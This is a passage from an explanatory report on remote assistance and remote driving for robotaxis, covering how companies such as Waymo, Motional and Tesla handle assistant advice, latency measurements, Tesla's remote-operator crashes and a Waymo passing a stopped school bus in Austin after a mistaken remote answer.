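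Only a car that never needs its occupant to drive can serve everyone who is asleep, drunk or unable to drive. A private Level 4 car would also need to stop a drunk owner from taking the wheel mid-trip. Where traffic cones made the route unclear, it would have to find its way alone or get advice from someone outside the car.

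## Remote assistance, from the car's question to its next move

Suppose the car in the night scene has nobody at the wheel and is approaching the fallen cones at 50 km/h. It estimates a 17% chance that the right lane is closed, far above the 0.1% threshold for requesting help, so it slows down and sends a question to a remote assistant.

Waymo's 2024 blog post *Fleet response* describes a similar case. When one of the company's cars reaches an unusual arrangement of cones, it may ask an assistant which lane the cones close. The assistant sees live video from the outside cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected around the car. They can also rewind the video, which would help if the car has already passed the advance warning signs.

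### From question to answer

Tandon and colleagues argue that companies need to formalise remote assistants' guidance so that a vehicle can interpret it without ambiguity. At the cones, "keep left" could mean staying in the left lane or passing to the left of the nearest cone. The assistant can avoid this problem by choosing between two lanes highlighted on the car's map. This can work even though the map is wrong about which lanes are open.

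Waymo's assistants have to pass a test for each type of request. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, a request goes only to an available assistant certified for that type. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. After answering, the assistant returns to a shared pool and may help a different car next.

Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, propose a more elaborate system that would rank waiting requests by features such as urgency and vehicle type, then match each one to an operator by qualifications and perhaps by measured alertness. They built a 175-screen prototype of a tablet interface and tested it with 14 experienced remote operators. The tablet offers commands that suit the car's reason for stopping, such as "Bypass from Left" when a branch blocks the road.

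This design assumes that the car can usually identify why it is stuck, but at the cones it may not be able to. If the software reports the cones as an obstacle, the menu may offer ways around them, even though they mark the edge of a closed lane. An interface therefore also needs a way for the assistant to indicate that the car's question is the wrong one.

Waymo says its remote assistants answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average. The data link adds less than a second, so the assistant spends nearly all of that time looking and deciding. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 139 metres in ten seconds, so it usually has to slow down or stop to keep a choice of lanes.

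The company also says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. In the night scene, the car might get a clearer view of the arrow board as it creeps closer, or detect the vehicle ahead merging left. A low threshold for requesting help should produce a high share of unneeded requests. If a car requests help whenever it estimates a 1% chance that the lane is closed, and its estimates are accurate, the lane will be open 99 times out of 100.

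However, when a car resolves its own request, that shows only that the software became confident enough to continue. It could have done so for a bad reason, such as a second misleading sign. Waymo keeps its request figures confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often its cars resolved requests wrongly.

### Checking the answer before moving

Suppose the assistant answers that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) describes almost exactly this case, including the knocked-over cones. The ADS checks the answer against its own view of the left lane, looking for obstacles. The car proceeds if the two agree, but if they conflict, it can ask for clarification or stay where it is.

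The car may also accept the answer but wait before acting on it. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed following a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross its path. In the night scene, the car would likewise wait for a van alongside it to pass before merging. If the car detected a worker standing in the left lane, it should refuse the advice and ask again. Sometimes the car will stay stopped despite the advice, and Waymo may have to send someone to drive it away.

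An answer can be correct when the assistant gives it and wrong by the time the car acts. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAVQA*, list questions with this problem. One is whether to use the left lane at a lane closure, where the right answer may change from "yes" to "wait" within the delay. If τ is the total delay and λ is the risk the designer will accept, they count an action as safe when

P(no collision when the action starts, τ seconds after the assistant saw the scene) > 1 − λ.

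Their interface predicts where other road users will be and shades the areas that become dangerous as the delay grows. The car's planner also rejects waypoints (points for the car to drive through) that the car has already passed, and movements the car cannot physically make. In simulations with artificial operator delays, the system cut collisions by a factor of up to nine compared with one that ignored delay. The gain over a commercial system would probably be smaller, because companies say their cars already check for outdated advice. May Mobility, for example, blocks expired commands.

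None of these checks can establish that a lane is open to traffic. A closed lane may be empty for the first 200 metres, so a path into it would pass every collision test. To decide whether the lane is open, the car needs to weigh the assistant's reliability against its own estimate.

If assistants are right 99% of the time, an answer of "right lane closed" raises the car's estimate from 17% to 95%, and it should merge left. An answer of "right lane open" lowers the estimate to 0.2%. That is still twice the threshold for requesting help, so the car should consult a second assistant before entering the right lane. If the second assistant independently agreed, the estimate would fall to about 0.002%. A car can therefore act on one assistant's warning, but it should get more evidence before acting on reassurance. None of the letters to the senator describes such a rule.

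### Forms of advice, from a fact to an exception

Answering a factual question gives the assistant the least direct influence. If the assistant says that the cones close the right lane, the ADS still chooses when to merge, which path to take and how fast to drive. It can check that the left lane is clear and that other vehicles are using it, but it must rely on the assistant for the meaning of the cones.

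An assistant can also approve the car's own plan. Motional's robotaxis stop and send a proposed plan along with the request, and the assistant approves it or suggests another. Because the car's planner produced the path, the car can follow it and keep checking it for obstacles. But the assistant has to notice if the plan is wrong for the road, for example because it runs through the gap in the cones.

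When the car offers several plans, the assistant can choose among them, but the right path may not be included. If the software cannot work out that the left lane leads past the closure, all of its suggestions may be bad. Drawing a path or placing waypoints lets the assistant go beyond those suggestions. The car can still check the drawn path for collisions and for turns that are too sharp, but it relies on the assistant to make sure the path is legal and leads somewhere useful.

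Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, compared these methods in simulated motorway roadworks. The 23 participants guided one to four cars at a time by choosing among suggested paths, clicking waypoints or drawing a line with the mouse. They had two minutes to get every car through a 600-metre stretch.

| Result | Choosing a path | Placing waypoints | Drawing a line |
|---|---|---|---|
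| Usability (out of 100, higher is better) | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Workload (out of 20, lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Smallest number of inputs at the standard zoom | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Cars strayed about a quarter less from the middle of the lane when participants chose among suggested paths. Participants left the most requests unfinished when they had to draw a path, especially with four cars waiting.

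The experiment favoured choosing from suggested paths, because at least one of them was always good. The participants were 18 to 28 years old and had no experience of the job, and the simulated data link had no delay. The cars avoided collisions but did not check whether a path led out of the roadworks. Colley and colleagues recommend suggested paths as the normal method, with waypoints for when none of the suggestions works. This recommendation seems right for the fallen cones, where the car's suggestions are least reliable.

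Correcting what the car thinks an object is can demand more trust than drawing a path. Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, simulated a car that stops for a steaming manhole cover. The planner tries to get as far as possible along its route while staying between a left and a right boundary and not passing a stopping point:

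distance along the route ≤ stopping point.

The software had put the stopping point just before the manhole. The remote operator moved that point to the far side, and the planner then planned a path straight through what it still represented as an obstacle. The car could still check for everything else on the road, but it could no longer protect itself against a mistake about that object, so the operator had to watch the whole manoeuvre, ready to stop the car. The interface kept resending the operator's approval as the car moved, to guard against connection errors.

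In this demonstration, the operator took 26 seconds after the request to understand the scene and move the stopping point, and 4 more to approve the new path. The car was driving itself normally again 47 seconds after the request. It had stood still for 25 seconds before requesting help, because the designers used a long standstill as the sign that it needed help. A car that detected its own uncertainty at the cones could send the request much sooner.

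An assistant can also permit an exception to a normal rule. In another of Le Large and colleagues' simulations, a concrete barrier had fallen off a truck and blocked a lane with solid lines on both sides. The operator marked part of the shoulder as drivable, and the planner found a path around the barrier. In an example from Waymo, whose cars do not normally use private driveways, an assistant guided a car on a blocked, narrow street to use one so that a truck could get past. In both cases, the car can check that the space is empty and wide enough, but it usually requests help because it cannot check whether the exception is justified.

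### Six companies' systems

In 2026 letters to Senator Markey, including Interiano's for Aurora, six companies said that the ADS keeps driving and makes the final decision. Tesla also replied, but it allows remote driving as a last resort.

| Company | What an assistant can do | What the ADS does with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Uses or rejects it, and refuses unsafe paths |
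| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Decides whether and how to follow it |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row | Checks again when it is about to move, and stays put if an object is in the path |
| Aurora | Give information or advice, for example at an unusual road closure | Follows it only if it can find a safe way to do so |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | Validates it, and can reject, adjust or delay it |
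| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | Overrides input that could create a risk |

Motional and Waymo differ most clearly in when their cars request help. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they contact an assistant. Waymo's cars may request help as an extra precaution even when the software could confidently proceed. At the cones, Waymo's approach could avoid a stop in the only open lane, but the assistant would be viewing a scene that is still changing.

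Waymo's assistants do not watch particular cars between requests, while Zoox says its team monitors the fleet and gives guidance when a robotaxi requests it. Zoox's staff can see what the ADS detects and its planned next move. That could help at the cones, because a planned path into the right lane would show an assistant what the software got wrong.

None of the letters reports how often a car rejects advice, or how often it accepts advice that turns out to be wrong. A high rejection rate could mean that the check works well, that assistants often make mistakes or that cars are too cautious. The assurance that the ADS can refuse unsafe advice describes its design, and readers can't judge how well it performs without these figures.

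Motional gives the most specific evidence of progress. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped cars past unusual static obstacles. The share is now about 6%, which Motional credits to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. But the share could also have fallen because other requests increased. For example, if its cars made 90 obstacle requests and 10 others over some distance in 2022, and still make 10 others over that distance, obstacle requests must have fallen to fewer than one. If they now make 100 others, obstacle requests have fallen to about six, but total requests have risen slightly, from 100 to about 106.

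Motional's cars have therefore almost certainly become much better at passing obstacles, though they may not need less help overall. Passing an obstacle is also easier than handling roadworks, because a car can drive around a parked lorry without determining why it is there, but it has to interpret a row of cones.

### How answers become training data

A log of the request at the cones could contain the camera images, the map, the car's estimate, the assistant's answer and what the car did next. Engineers can pair the images with the answer to make a labelled example, here a row of fallen cones labelled "right lane closed". They add it to thousands of others, retrain the software, and test it on similar scenes that it was not trained on. Motional says that paths its staff have reviewed, combined with data from the car, can become "high-confidence training data" that the whole fleet learns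 from.

Such examples are valuable because they come from situations the software itself got into. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robotics paper, traces this idea to DAgger, a method in which an expert specifies what to do in the states that the learner's own behaviour produces. Recordings of good human drivers would mostly show cars that had merged left well before the cones, and rarely a car stopped in the right lane with its nose towards the gap, a position in which a robotaxi may need guidance.

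Human corrections can be poor training data, however. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks and intervened when they thought a robot was failing or making too little progress. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Remote assistants' answers are probably more accurate, because telling a car which lane is closed is simpler than controlling a robot's movements. A company should still check those answers before using them for training.

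One way to do so is to have several people label the same recording. If each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three would be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But their mistakes may not be independent, because all three would see the same dark video with the same cones out of view. What happened next is better evidence, such as whether other traffic stayed out of the lane or the car met a barrier 300 metres later.

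A machine can also learn when to ask for help from logged answers. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) used records of 27 people guiding an exploring robot to build a model of the waypoints that novices and experts would choose. Researchers can use the model to simulate human help of varying quality without a person in every trial. A robotaxi company could use the same approach to test whether a request at the cones is still worthwhile if the assistant is inexperienced.

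This material comes only from cars that requested help, so no assistant labels the scene when a car drives into a closed lane without a request. Training on the assistants' answers alone could improve how the software handles closures it already flags as uncertain, without correcting the errors it fails to detect. To find those errors, a company would also need to review a random sample of drives past cones, along with every case where a passenger complained or a road agency's data conflicted with the car's choice.

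### The industry's best practice

Much of the companies' language comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme linked to SAE International. Its voluntary *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (AVSC, 2023) follows SAE's definition of remote assistance. Aurora says it led the effort to clarify the definitions. Waymo says the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its programme against the document in 2025 and confirmed that it complied.

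The best practice divides remote assistance into collecting data from the vehicle, defining the triggers for a request, and responding. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes the best practice's main example, in which construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary painted lines lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle is not normally allowed to drive. The ADS detects the lines but requests confirmation before following them. An assistant looks at the sensor data and tells the ADS it may proceed.

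This example is much easier than the night scene because the temporary lines are clear and the car has already worked out what to do. The assistant only has to grant permission. With fallen cones and conflicting signs, the assistant also has to interpret the scene.

The document also treats remote assistance as not safety-critical, meaning assistants are not responsible for noticing a danger and intervening. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that the vehicle therefore remains fully responsible for operating safely. He considers frequent requests potentially costly but not a safety problem. The danger, in his view, is a car that should ask for help but instead drives on "confused without realizing it". Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes fit that description, at least where the software failed to recognise the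 construction zone.

The exclusion is harder to defend once a car asks for help. AVSC describes the triggers as circumstances that exceed what the ADS is designed to handle. A car that cannot tell which lane is open may also be unable to tell when an assistant has named the wrong one. The best practice can make the car responsible for that mistake without enabling the car to detect it. AVSC (2026) has since published a second best practice, on assistants' training and human factors, which suggests the industry thinks the quality of their answers matters.

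### Whether advice that decides the route is still advice

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) summarizes the industry's position in its title. An assistant answers a specific question, and the ADS may use or reject the answer. Motional writes in its letter that its assistants cannot "drive the car". Supporters can point out that the car can stay where it is if no answer comes, whereas a remote driver who stopped responding would leave a moving car with no one in control.

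The British definition supports the companies, because BSI allows a remote assistant to give an ADS "revised goals and/or tasks", which seems to include using a different lane. By that standard, input that greatly affects the route can still count as advice.

Researchers do not agree on where remote assistance ends and remote driving begins. Colley and colleagues class drawing a line as remote assistance, but they note that the survey they took the method from classes it as remote driving. They chose remote assistance partly because the car in their simulator controlled its own speed and avoided collisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal at the UN to define remote help as support for "tactical functions" would replace a passage stating that the working group had reached no consensus.

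The main objection is that a right to refuse means little if the car has no grounds for refusing. In the calculation above, a single answer moved the estimate from 17% to either 95% or 0.2%. The car would merge left after one answer and, under a simple rule that accepted any reassurance, continue into the right lane after the other. If its sensors found nothing wrong with either path, the assistant would have chosen the lane, even though the ADS did all the steering and braking.

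The type of input is a poor guide to how much the remote assistant decides. Even a factual answer can determine what the car does, while a detailed path drawn around a parked van may decide very little if the car can detect and reject a bad path. A better test is whether the car would have detected the mistake if the assistant had given the opposite answer. Whatever the company calls the job, the assistant was advising if the car would have detected the mistake and made the decision if it would not.

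"Advice" fairly describes how remote assistance systems control the car's movements, but it understates the assistant's role in choosing a lane at confusing roadworks. Waymo's first freeway recall also suggests that this role is important, because the remedy included more remote assistance for cars that had entered a construction zone. A company that relies on assistants to make a dangerous situation safer should test their answers as it tests its software. It could replay recorded closures, deliberately give the car the wrong answer, and count how often the car drives into the closed lane.

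## Remote driving and the effect of delay

Advice helps only if the automated driving system (ADS) can carry it out. Suppose a remote assistant tells the car in the night scene that the left lane is open, but the software cannot find an acceptable path past the cones. A remote driver could then steer the car through from a desk with a wheel, pedals and a screen. The software no longer has to find the path, but there is a delay before the driver sees the road and another before the car responds to the driver.

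### Where half a second goes

Remote driving works as a loop. A camera on the car captures an image, and the car's computer compresses it and sends it over a mobile network. A computer at the remote station decompresses and displays it. The remote driver looks, decides and turns the wheel. The command travels back over the network, and a motor steers the car. The driver can judge the result only when a newer image arrives.

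Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) timed this loop, excluding the driver's reaction, with a test car in a Luxembourg car park (*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*). They put motion sensors on the car's steering wheel and the remote one. When the car's wheel began to turn, a lamp lit in front of the camera, and a light sensor on the remote screen recorded when the lamp appeared there. On a 5G network, the loop took 499 milliseconds on average.

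| Part of the loop | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the image | 120 ms |
| Car's computer prepares and compresses it | 39 ms |
| Network carries it to the remote station | 15 ms |
| Remote computer unpacks it | 10 ms |
| Screen displays it | 8 ms |
| Remote steering wheel reports its position | 5 ms |
| Computers at both ends process the command | 20 ms |
| Network carries the command to the car | 10 ms |
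| Car's steering responds | 270 ms |

The researchers estimated the camera and steering delays by subtracting the parts they could measure from the total. Even so, the network clearly accounted for only about 5% of the delay. Switching from 4G to 5G shortened the median delay by only 18 ms, so a faster camera or steering motor would have helped this car more than a faster network. However, the car was stationary and near the remote station, and the connection could be slower and less steady if the car were moving or farther away.

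An earlier trial from the same university used a Kia Soul on a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg City. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured an average delay of 202 ms from camera to screen, with readings from 150 ms to more than 300 ms. The steering sometimes lagged the command by up to 750 ms. They considered the system safe only below 20 km/h.

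### Steady delay, varying delay and lost connections

A remote driver can partly adapt to a steady delay by steering earlier. That is harder if the delay keeps changing, because the driver does not know how old the image is. If the connection fails completely, the car has to stop by itself. The average delay is therefore not enough to assess a data link.

Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, drove a car in laps through the streets of Modena, Italy, at about 30 km/h while it sent the same video over 5G and over short-range radio to roadside receivers. The short-range radio had a delay of 2 to 3 ms, compared with 18 to 20 ms for 5G, but it cut out abruptly where buildings blocked the signal or no receiver was nearby. The 5G network covered the whole route, but only about 90% of packets arrived at some junctions and in some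 built-up streets. Cauchi and colleagues recommend using both links, with short-range radio at the most dangerous places.

They also conclude that remote driving is feasible, because the delay from camera to screen was 162 to 178 ms. That delay is above the 100 to 150 ms they give as the usual target for remote driving, and it excludes the command and the car's response, which took another 306 ms in Luxembourg.

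Coverage varies even more over longer distances. A study published in 2019 measured mobile networks over about 5,200 km of driving and found so much variation that remote driving would not always have been available. Signal strength and switches between radio technologies seemed to matter, while the car's speed did not. An operator could approve only roads with a good record of coverage, but roadworks may appear on any road.

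### How far the car travels in the meantime

The distance a car covers before it responds is

distance = speed × delay.

| Speed | 0.3 s delay | 0.5 s delay | 0.5 s delay plus 1 s to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph (3 km/h) | 0.27 m | 0.45 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 1.3 m | 2.2 m | 6.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 6.9 m | 21 m |
| 105 km/h | 8.8 m | 15 m | 44 m |

Suppose a worker steps out from behind the cones while a remote driver is taking the car past at 50 km/h. A driver in the car who reacted in one second and braked at 4 m/s² would stop in about 38 metres. A remote driver with the same reaction time and braking, but an extra half-second of delay, would need about 45 metres, and the car would still be travelling at about 27 km/h after 38 metres. This comparison assumes that the brakes respond as slowly as the steering did in Luxembourg, and real brakes may be quicker.

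Delay affects steering differently, because the driver has to make small corrections constantly. If the car is pointing 3 degrees away from the lane's direction, it drifts 36 centimetres sideways in the 6.9 metres it covers during the delay at 50 km/h. A driver who has already steered to correct this may see that the car has not yet turned and steer further. Both corrections then take effect one after the other, so the car swings too far and the driver has to steer back.

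Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, show that remote driving can deteriorate suddenly as delay increases. They used lane-keeping software as the remote driver, so that differences in human reactions would not affect the results, and ran 180 simulated drives at 30 km/h on roads with right-angle turns and long curves. The software completed every route with up to 150 ms of video delay, but fewer than half with 225 ms, because the car began to weave. Delaying the commands as well made it fail sooner.

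In 225 ms, a car at 30 km/h travels less than 2 metres. A person would probably cope better than this software, which steered by each delayed image as if it were current and did not predict the car's current position. The result is still a reason not to assume that driving gets worse in proportion to the delay. A remote driver might manage well on most days but lose control when the delay rises by less than a tenth of a second.

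### The 300-millisecond figure

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey warns that research suggests a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. Its source, *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), reports a simulator experiment with 28 people in several driving scenarios. Performance was already worse at about 300 ms, and participants lost confidence in remote driving during the experiment. Varying the delay did not necessarily make them drive worse, which is surprising because earlier research cited by Cauchi and colleagues found that people tolerate a small, steady delay better than a highly variable one.

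Driving in the simulator was already worse at a delay of 300 ms, so the experiment does not establish 300 ms as a safety limit. The drop in simulator performance also does not show how often crashes would occur. Other limits in the literature are even less relevant to cars. Provost and colleagues cite a recommended maximum of 170 ms from a 2007 review of remotely operated robots, and a 2002 study of multiplayer games in which performance began to suffer at 100 ms and became unacceptable above 500 ms.

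These limits are also hard to apply because researchers and companies measure different parts of the loop. A system with a 200 ms delay from camera to screen meets a 300 ms limit if only that delay counts, but the Luxembourg car had a similar camera-to-screen delay and a total delay of about 500 ms. A regulator setting a limit would need to apply it to the whole loop, specify the speed, and state how often the delay may exceed the limit.

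### What seven companies disclosed

Senator Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. His office published these one-way figures, from the letters and from later correspondence.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | Not published |
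| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| Tesla | None given | None given |

The companies may have measured delay between different points, so the figures are not a ranking. Motional's two numbers probably differ so much because video takes longer to compress and send than a short instruction. May Mobility has the lowest typical delay in the table but also the longest published worst case, so a low typical delay does not mean the worst delays are short.

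Waymo argues in its letter that the route through the network matters much more than physical distance, since its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The senator's office counters that latency from the overseas centres is two-thirds higher. Both observations are consistent with the speed of a signal in optical fibre, about 200,000 km per second. At that speed, 1,000 miles adds only 8 ms, which other delays can easily mask, while the roughly 12,000 km from Arizona to Waymo's centres in the Philippines add at least 60 ms, more than half of the difference in latency.

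Tesla's silence leaves the most important gap in the table, because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that allows remote staff to drive a car directly.

### Why a stopped car can wait for advice

A car stopped in front of the cones covers no distance during the delay. The correct response to its request for help also changes slowly, because a lane that was closed a quarter of a second ago is almost certainly still closed. Even if the car is moving at 50 km/h when it requests help, the extra 100 ms of delay from an overseas centre adds only 1.4 metres, far less than the car travels while the assistant looks and decides.

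Zoox told the senator that if an assistant's images are out of date, its robotaxi will not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a safety risk. This answer is convincing for a cyclist the car can detect, but less so for a flagger who has just turned a sign from SLOW to STOP, if the car asked for help because it could not interpret the sign. An image frozen for several seconds would be worse, so an assistant's screen should show clearly how old the image is.

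The senator's office notes that no research or federal standard has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous. A single limit would probably not be very useful, because the acceptable delay depends on what the assistant has to decide. An assistant can safely take a minute to decide which lane is closed, but not to decide whether the car can merge in front of a van.

### Two ways to move a stuck car

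Before driving a car remotely, Tesla's staff can change the destination or a waypoint, restart a system, or "nudge" the car a short distance forwards or backwards. If that fails, an operator can ask for direct control. According to Tesla's letter, the car has to be stationary when the operator's input begins, and the system first checks the connection quality and the car's condition. An operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the 10 mph cap applies from then on. These rules prevent a remote driver from having to take over a car at speed before understanding the scene.

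Waymo's 2 mph tool for clearing a freeway lane requires much less of the remote person. At that speed, if a stop command is delayed by 0.3 seconds, the car travels 27 centimetres further. The car cannot start weaving, because the steering angles are fixed and nobody is making continuous corrections. But fixed angles only suit a short, simple path, so the tool would not get a car through a winding gap between cones and a barrier.

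The Berlin company Vay uses remote driving as part of its normal service. In Las Vegas, its remote drivers bring an empty rental car to a customer, who then gets in and drives it. The remote drivers have to drive in ordinary city traffic, where a 10 mph limit would be impractical.

In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), Ole Hans, who works at Vay, and Adamy analysed 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car had to step in because of the remote driver's performance. The problems they identified included delay and the lack of physical feedback, since a remote driver cannot feel the car brake or lean and has to judge this from the screen. The cases are good evidence that people drive less well remotely than from inside the car, but they do not give a failure rate.

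### Tesla's crashes under remote control

US companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla. In July 2025, a car would not move forward, and the operator who took over drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, an operator helping with navigation hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, an operator was getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

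The first two crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The Houston crash caused only property damage.

The number had risen to five by late November. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter by the analyst Brad Munchen, counts them among 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over. In two of the reports, Tesla mentioned a remote operator only in the written description and not in the form's driver field, so a search by that field alone would miss both crashes.

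Crash reports include only trips that ended in a collision, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in them ended in one tells us nothing about the interventions that went well. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 attempts but a good record in 50,000. Tesla does not publish how often its staff drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate.

The reports do not establish that delay caused any of the crashes. At 9 mph, a half-second delay would have carried the car 2 metres closer to the barricade, which could have been enough to cause the collision. At 2 mph, it would have added only 45 centimetres, and the operator in Houston could not see the stump, so poor visibility is a more likely explanation for that crash. The speed cap probably limited the damage, since a car at 9 mph has about one-twelfth of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h (31 mph).

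Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. This is expected because the companies' staff do not drive the cars, and it does not prove that assistance is safer. If bad advice led to a crash, this count would not include it because the ADS would still have been driving.

### Ways to reduce the effect of delay

Limiting speed is the simplest remedy. If a company decides how far the car may travel before a command takes effect, the speed limit follows from

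maximum speed = permitted distance ÷ delay.

If a car may travel at most 2.2 metres during the delay, a delay of half a second limits its speed to about 10 mph. If the delay doubles, the limit should fall to 5 mph. A car that measures the delay continuously could adjust the limit itself, which would be safer than a fixed limit based on the average delay.

A predicted view helps the driver compensate for the delay. The remote computer keeps track of commands whose effects are not yet visible in the video, so it can calculate where the car will be when the next command takes effect and draw an outline there. At 10 mph with a half-second delay, the outline would be 2.2 metres ahead of the car's displayed position. The driver can then steer by the outline and is less likely to correct twice for the same error. But the computer can predict only the car's movement, so a worker who steps into the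 lane after the camera captured the image will not appear on the screen.

The remote driver can also send a planned path instead of steering commands. The car's computer follows the path and corrects small errors immediately, using current sensor readings. A half-second delay then postpones a change of route but no longer affects every movement of the wheel. This works well for a row of cones because the cones don't move. The car still has to know its position accurately. If its software also checks the path and can reject it, Shi and colleagues would call this remote assistance.

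*Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) combines prediction with a trajectory for the vehicle to follow. Nine people tested the framework on a simulator after practising with long delays. They were about 22 and had some experience of virtual driving, such as racing games, so they may have adapted more easily than other drivers would.

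All of these methods need a network connection. A second network, as in Modena, makes an outage less likely, but the car still needs a safe way to stop if both networks fail.

### Choosing between advice and remote driving

In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) argue that the choice between the two should depend on where the ADS gets stuck. They think companies often choose assistance for the wrong reason, which is that it is easier to build into an existing ADS. They consider a Level 4 truck that travels mostly on highways between depots, and go through six groups of conditions from PEGASUS, a German method for describing road scenarios.

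| Condition | Remote help that suits it better |
|---|---|
| Road layout, such as long gaps in lane markings | Driving |
| Signs, signals and toll stations | Driving for complex situations on the move, assistance at toll and weigh stations |
| Roadworks and crash scenes | Driving |
| Moving road users | Usually neither, because there is no time for a handover |
| Weather | Driving in poor visibility, assistance for changing the route |
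| Weak mobile coverage | Assistance |

They favour remote driving at roadworks because a person can take over the whole driving task and cope with temporary signs, flaggers and missing lines for as long as necessary. A remote assistant can resolve one question at a time, but the ADS still has to be able to drive through the site. They also say the ADS has to stop before it can get advice, which may disrupt traffic.

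This last point does not apply to every system, since Waymo's cars can request advice while moving. Taking over a moving truck remotely may have its own problems, and Hans and Walter leave the question of when it is safe to future research. Their comparison is based on reasoning about one kind of truck, not on measurements, and Hans's employer sells remote driving. Their table is also unclear about roadworks in areas with weak coverage, where the situation requires a remote driver but the network can support only a remote assistant.

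At the fallen cones, the car mainly needs to know whether the left lane is open. If the ADS can drive in that lane once an assistant confirms that it is open, advice is better than remote driving because delay does not affect the steering. Remote driving is more useful on a stretch that the software cannot handle at all, such as a long diversion with no usable lane markings. A 10 mph limit would make remote driving slow but tolerable on a city street. On a freeway, a car at 10 mph would take seven and a half minutes to get through 2 kilometres of roadworks, and other drivers might come up behind it at 105 km/h.

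## Mistakes by remote assistants

A stopped car can wait for advice with little harm, but the advice can be wrong. If a remote assistant misreads fallen cones and says the right lane is open, the car may drive into the roadworks. The best-documented mistake of this kind involved a school bus.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms (folding stop signs) stuck out from the driver's side. The road has no median, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. A vehicle equipped with an automated driving system passed the bus while it was loading, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation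 Safety Board (NTSB) that draws on video.

An empty oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

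The car's first decision was therefore correct, and the assistant's answer reversed it. If the car had stayed where it was until the bus drove away, it would have obeyed the law.

NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained why the assistant answered "No". The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the agency's findings. Distance is a poor explanation for the answer because the assistant was in the United States, where Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was stopped for much longer than that. A frozen or blurred image could still have contributed.

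The other drivers may also have contributed to the mistake. Following other traffic is often a good way to find the open lane at roadworks, but it would have been misleading in Austin, where four drivers had already passed the bus illegally when the assistant answered. An assistant who saw them could have inferred that the signals were off, although there is no evidence yet that this happened.

### A recall for a different fault

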